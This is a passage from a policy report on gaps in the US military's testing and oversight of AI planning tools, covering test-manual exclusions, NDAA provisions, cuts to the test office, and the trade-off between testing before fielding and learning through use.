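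The rules for AI have a more serious gap, because the test manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and tools such as Omega that use reinforcement learning. It says that it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. For other AI, the manual calls for much of what a buyer should want, including tests of whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour, checks on compressed models and monitoring after fielding.

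The Pentagon has other guidance for testing during development, including its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). But its developmental testing office writes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools it needs are "still emerging".

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces a section of the annual defence law in which Congress orders that a standard framework for assessing AI models be ready by June 2027. The department must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by January 2028. Military planning systems can qualify as major, but only if they have at least 500 users a year and meet a condition on how much harm could result if the system were compromised. Maven, with more than 100,000 users,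 meets the first condition. A tool that advises 20 analysts on how many submarines to buy would not be covered, though its advice might shape the navy for 30 years.

The same law limits spending on the Pentagon's joint command-and-control initiative until the department provides a framework for measuring progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The law also sets up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI. Sandboxes would be a good place to test planning tools with the reworded problems and planted faults.

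The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act may add a programme for reporting AI incidents, which would help to find errors too rare to appear in a single trial. The House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee text with sections on incident reporting and rapid deployment of AI models. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Neither version is law, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes work on a negotiated text.

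### The cut to the test office

Rules need people to apply them. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says that a review found redundant and non-essential functions and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

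Reports of the cut's size differ because they count different things. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) compares 94 employees with the new total of 45. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives government auditors' figures for authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 to 173. That is about two programmes per civilian post before the cut and nearly six after, though not every post involves overseeing programmes.

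Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might suffer but that safety might not, since the services still run their own tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of one contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

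For AI planning tools, the loss of expertise may matter more than the number of programmes. Somebody has to write the missing procedures for generative AI, and an office with six programmes per post has little time to do it. Outsiders have also lost a source of evidence, because the office's unclassified annual reports had all disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from critics of the cut.

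### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for its equipment under Defence Standard 00-56, and in 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for testing AI for well-defined uses throughout its life cycle. These documents set principles and procedures but largely leave each programme to decide how good a plan has to be.

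China publishes much less about how it tests such tools. Its procurement documents describe AI decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, according to War on the Rocks. An army with that aim needs stronger evidence that the tool itself is reliable, because weaker officers will catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Test before fielding, or learn through use

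The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) favours learning through use. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. So the board cannot waive Section 1533, but it could presumably waive parts of the test manual. Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

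There are serious reasons to field these tools quickly. AI models change so fast that by the end of a two-year test, nobody would still be using the software tested. Operators also find faults that test planners did not foresee, and the strategy calls for their feedback "within days not years". Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a staff writes a plan a day and makes serious errors in 20% of them, and a new tool would halve that rate. Testing the tool for 180 days before use would mean 18 bad plans that it could have prevented.

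If the tool would instead raise the error rate to 25%, using it for those 180 days would add nine bad plans. On these numbers, testing first is the better choice only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that the tool is worse than the staff. The case for testing first is much stronger if one of the nine bad plans could lead to the loss of a fleet, or if every headquarters makes the same mistake on the same day.

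Kane and Chaudhry argue for evaluation first, but they don't defend the old system. They think the Pentagon needed to remove many of its barriers, and that testing once and then deploying forever makes no sense for models that keep changing. But they argue that rushing is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. They also note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, add that competition with other states can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation.

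Learning through use works only if somebody records what happened and has something to compare it with. The strategy requires measures of usage and "mission impact". Usage is weak evidence that plans are good, so the value of these measures depends almost entirely on how the department defines impact. The strategy also subjects exercises that do not meaningfully include AI to a funding review, which could make comparison harder. A commander might reasonably decide that it is safer to give every staff the tool, leaving no staff without it for comparison.

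A staged introduction would address much of both arguments. Suppose 12 headquarters are due to receive a tool over six months, and only six can have it in the first three months. The Pentagon could draw lots for the first six, then have judges compare plans from both groups without knowing which group produced them. No headquarters would wait longer than the schedule already required, and the department would have a fair comparison before the second group started. War on the Rocks proposes a single pilot headquarters, which would be easier to arrange, but any improvement there might be due to an unusually good staff rather than the tool.

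This approach suits decisions that repeat and can be reversed, such as resupply plans and many weapon pairings. It does not suit force structure, because the ministry would see how the forces perform in use only decades after buying them. The ministry therefore needs evidence before it buys, from competing models, free-play games and graded forecasts of the assumptions. Even all of this evidence together would not prove the fifth claim.
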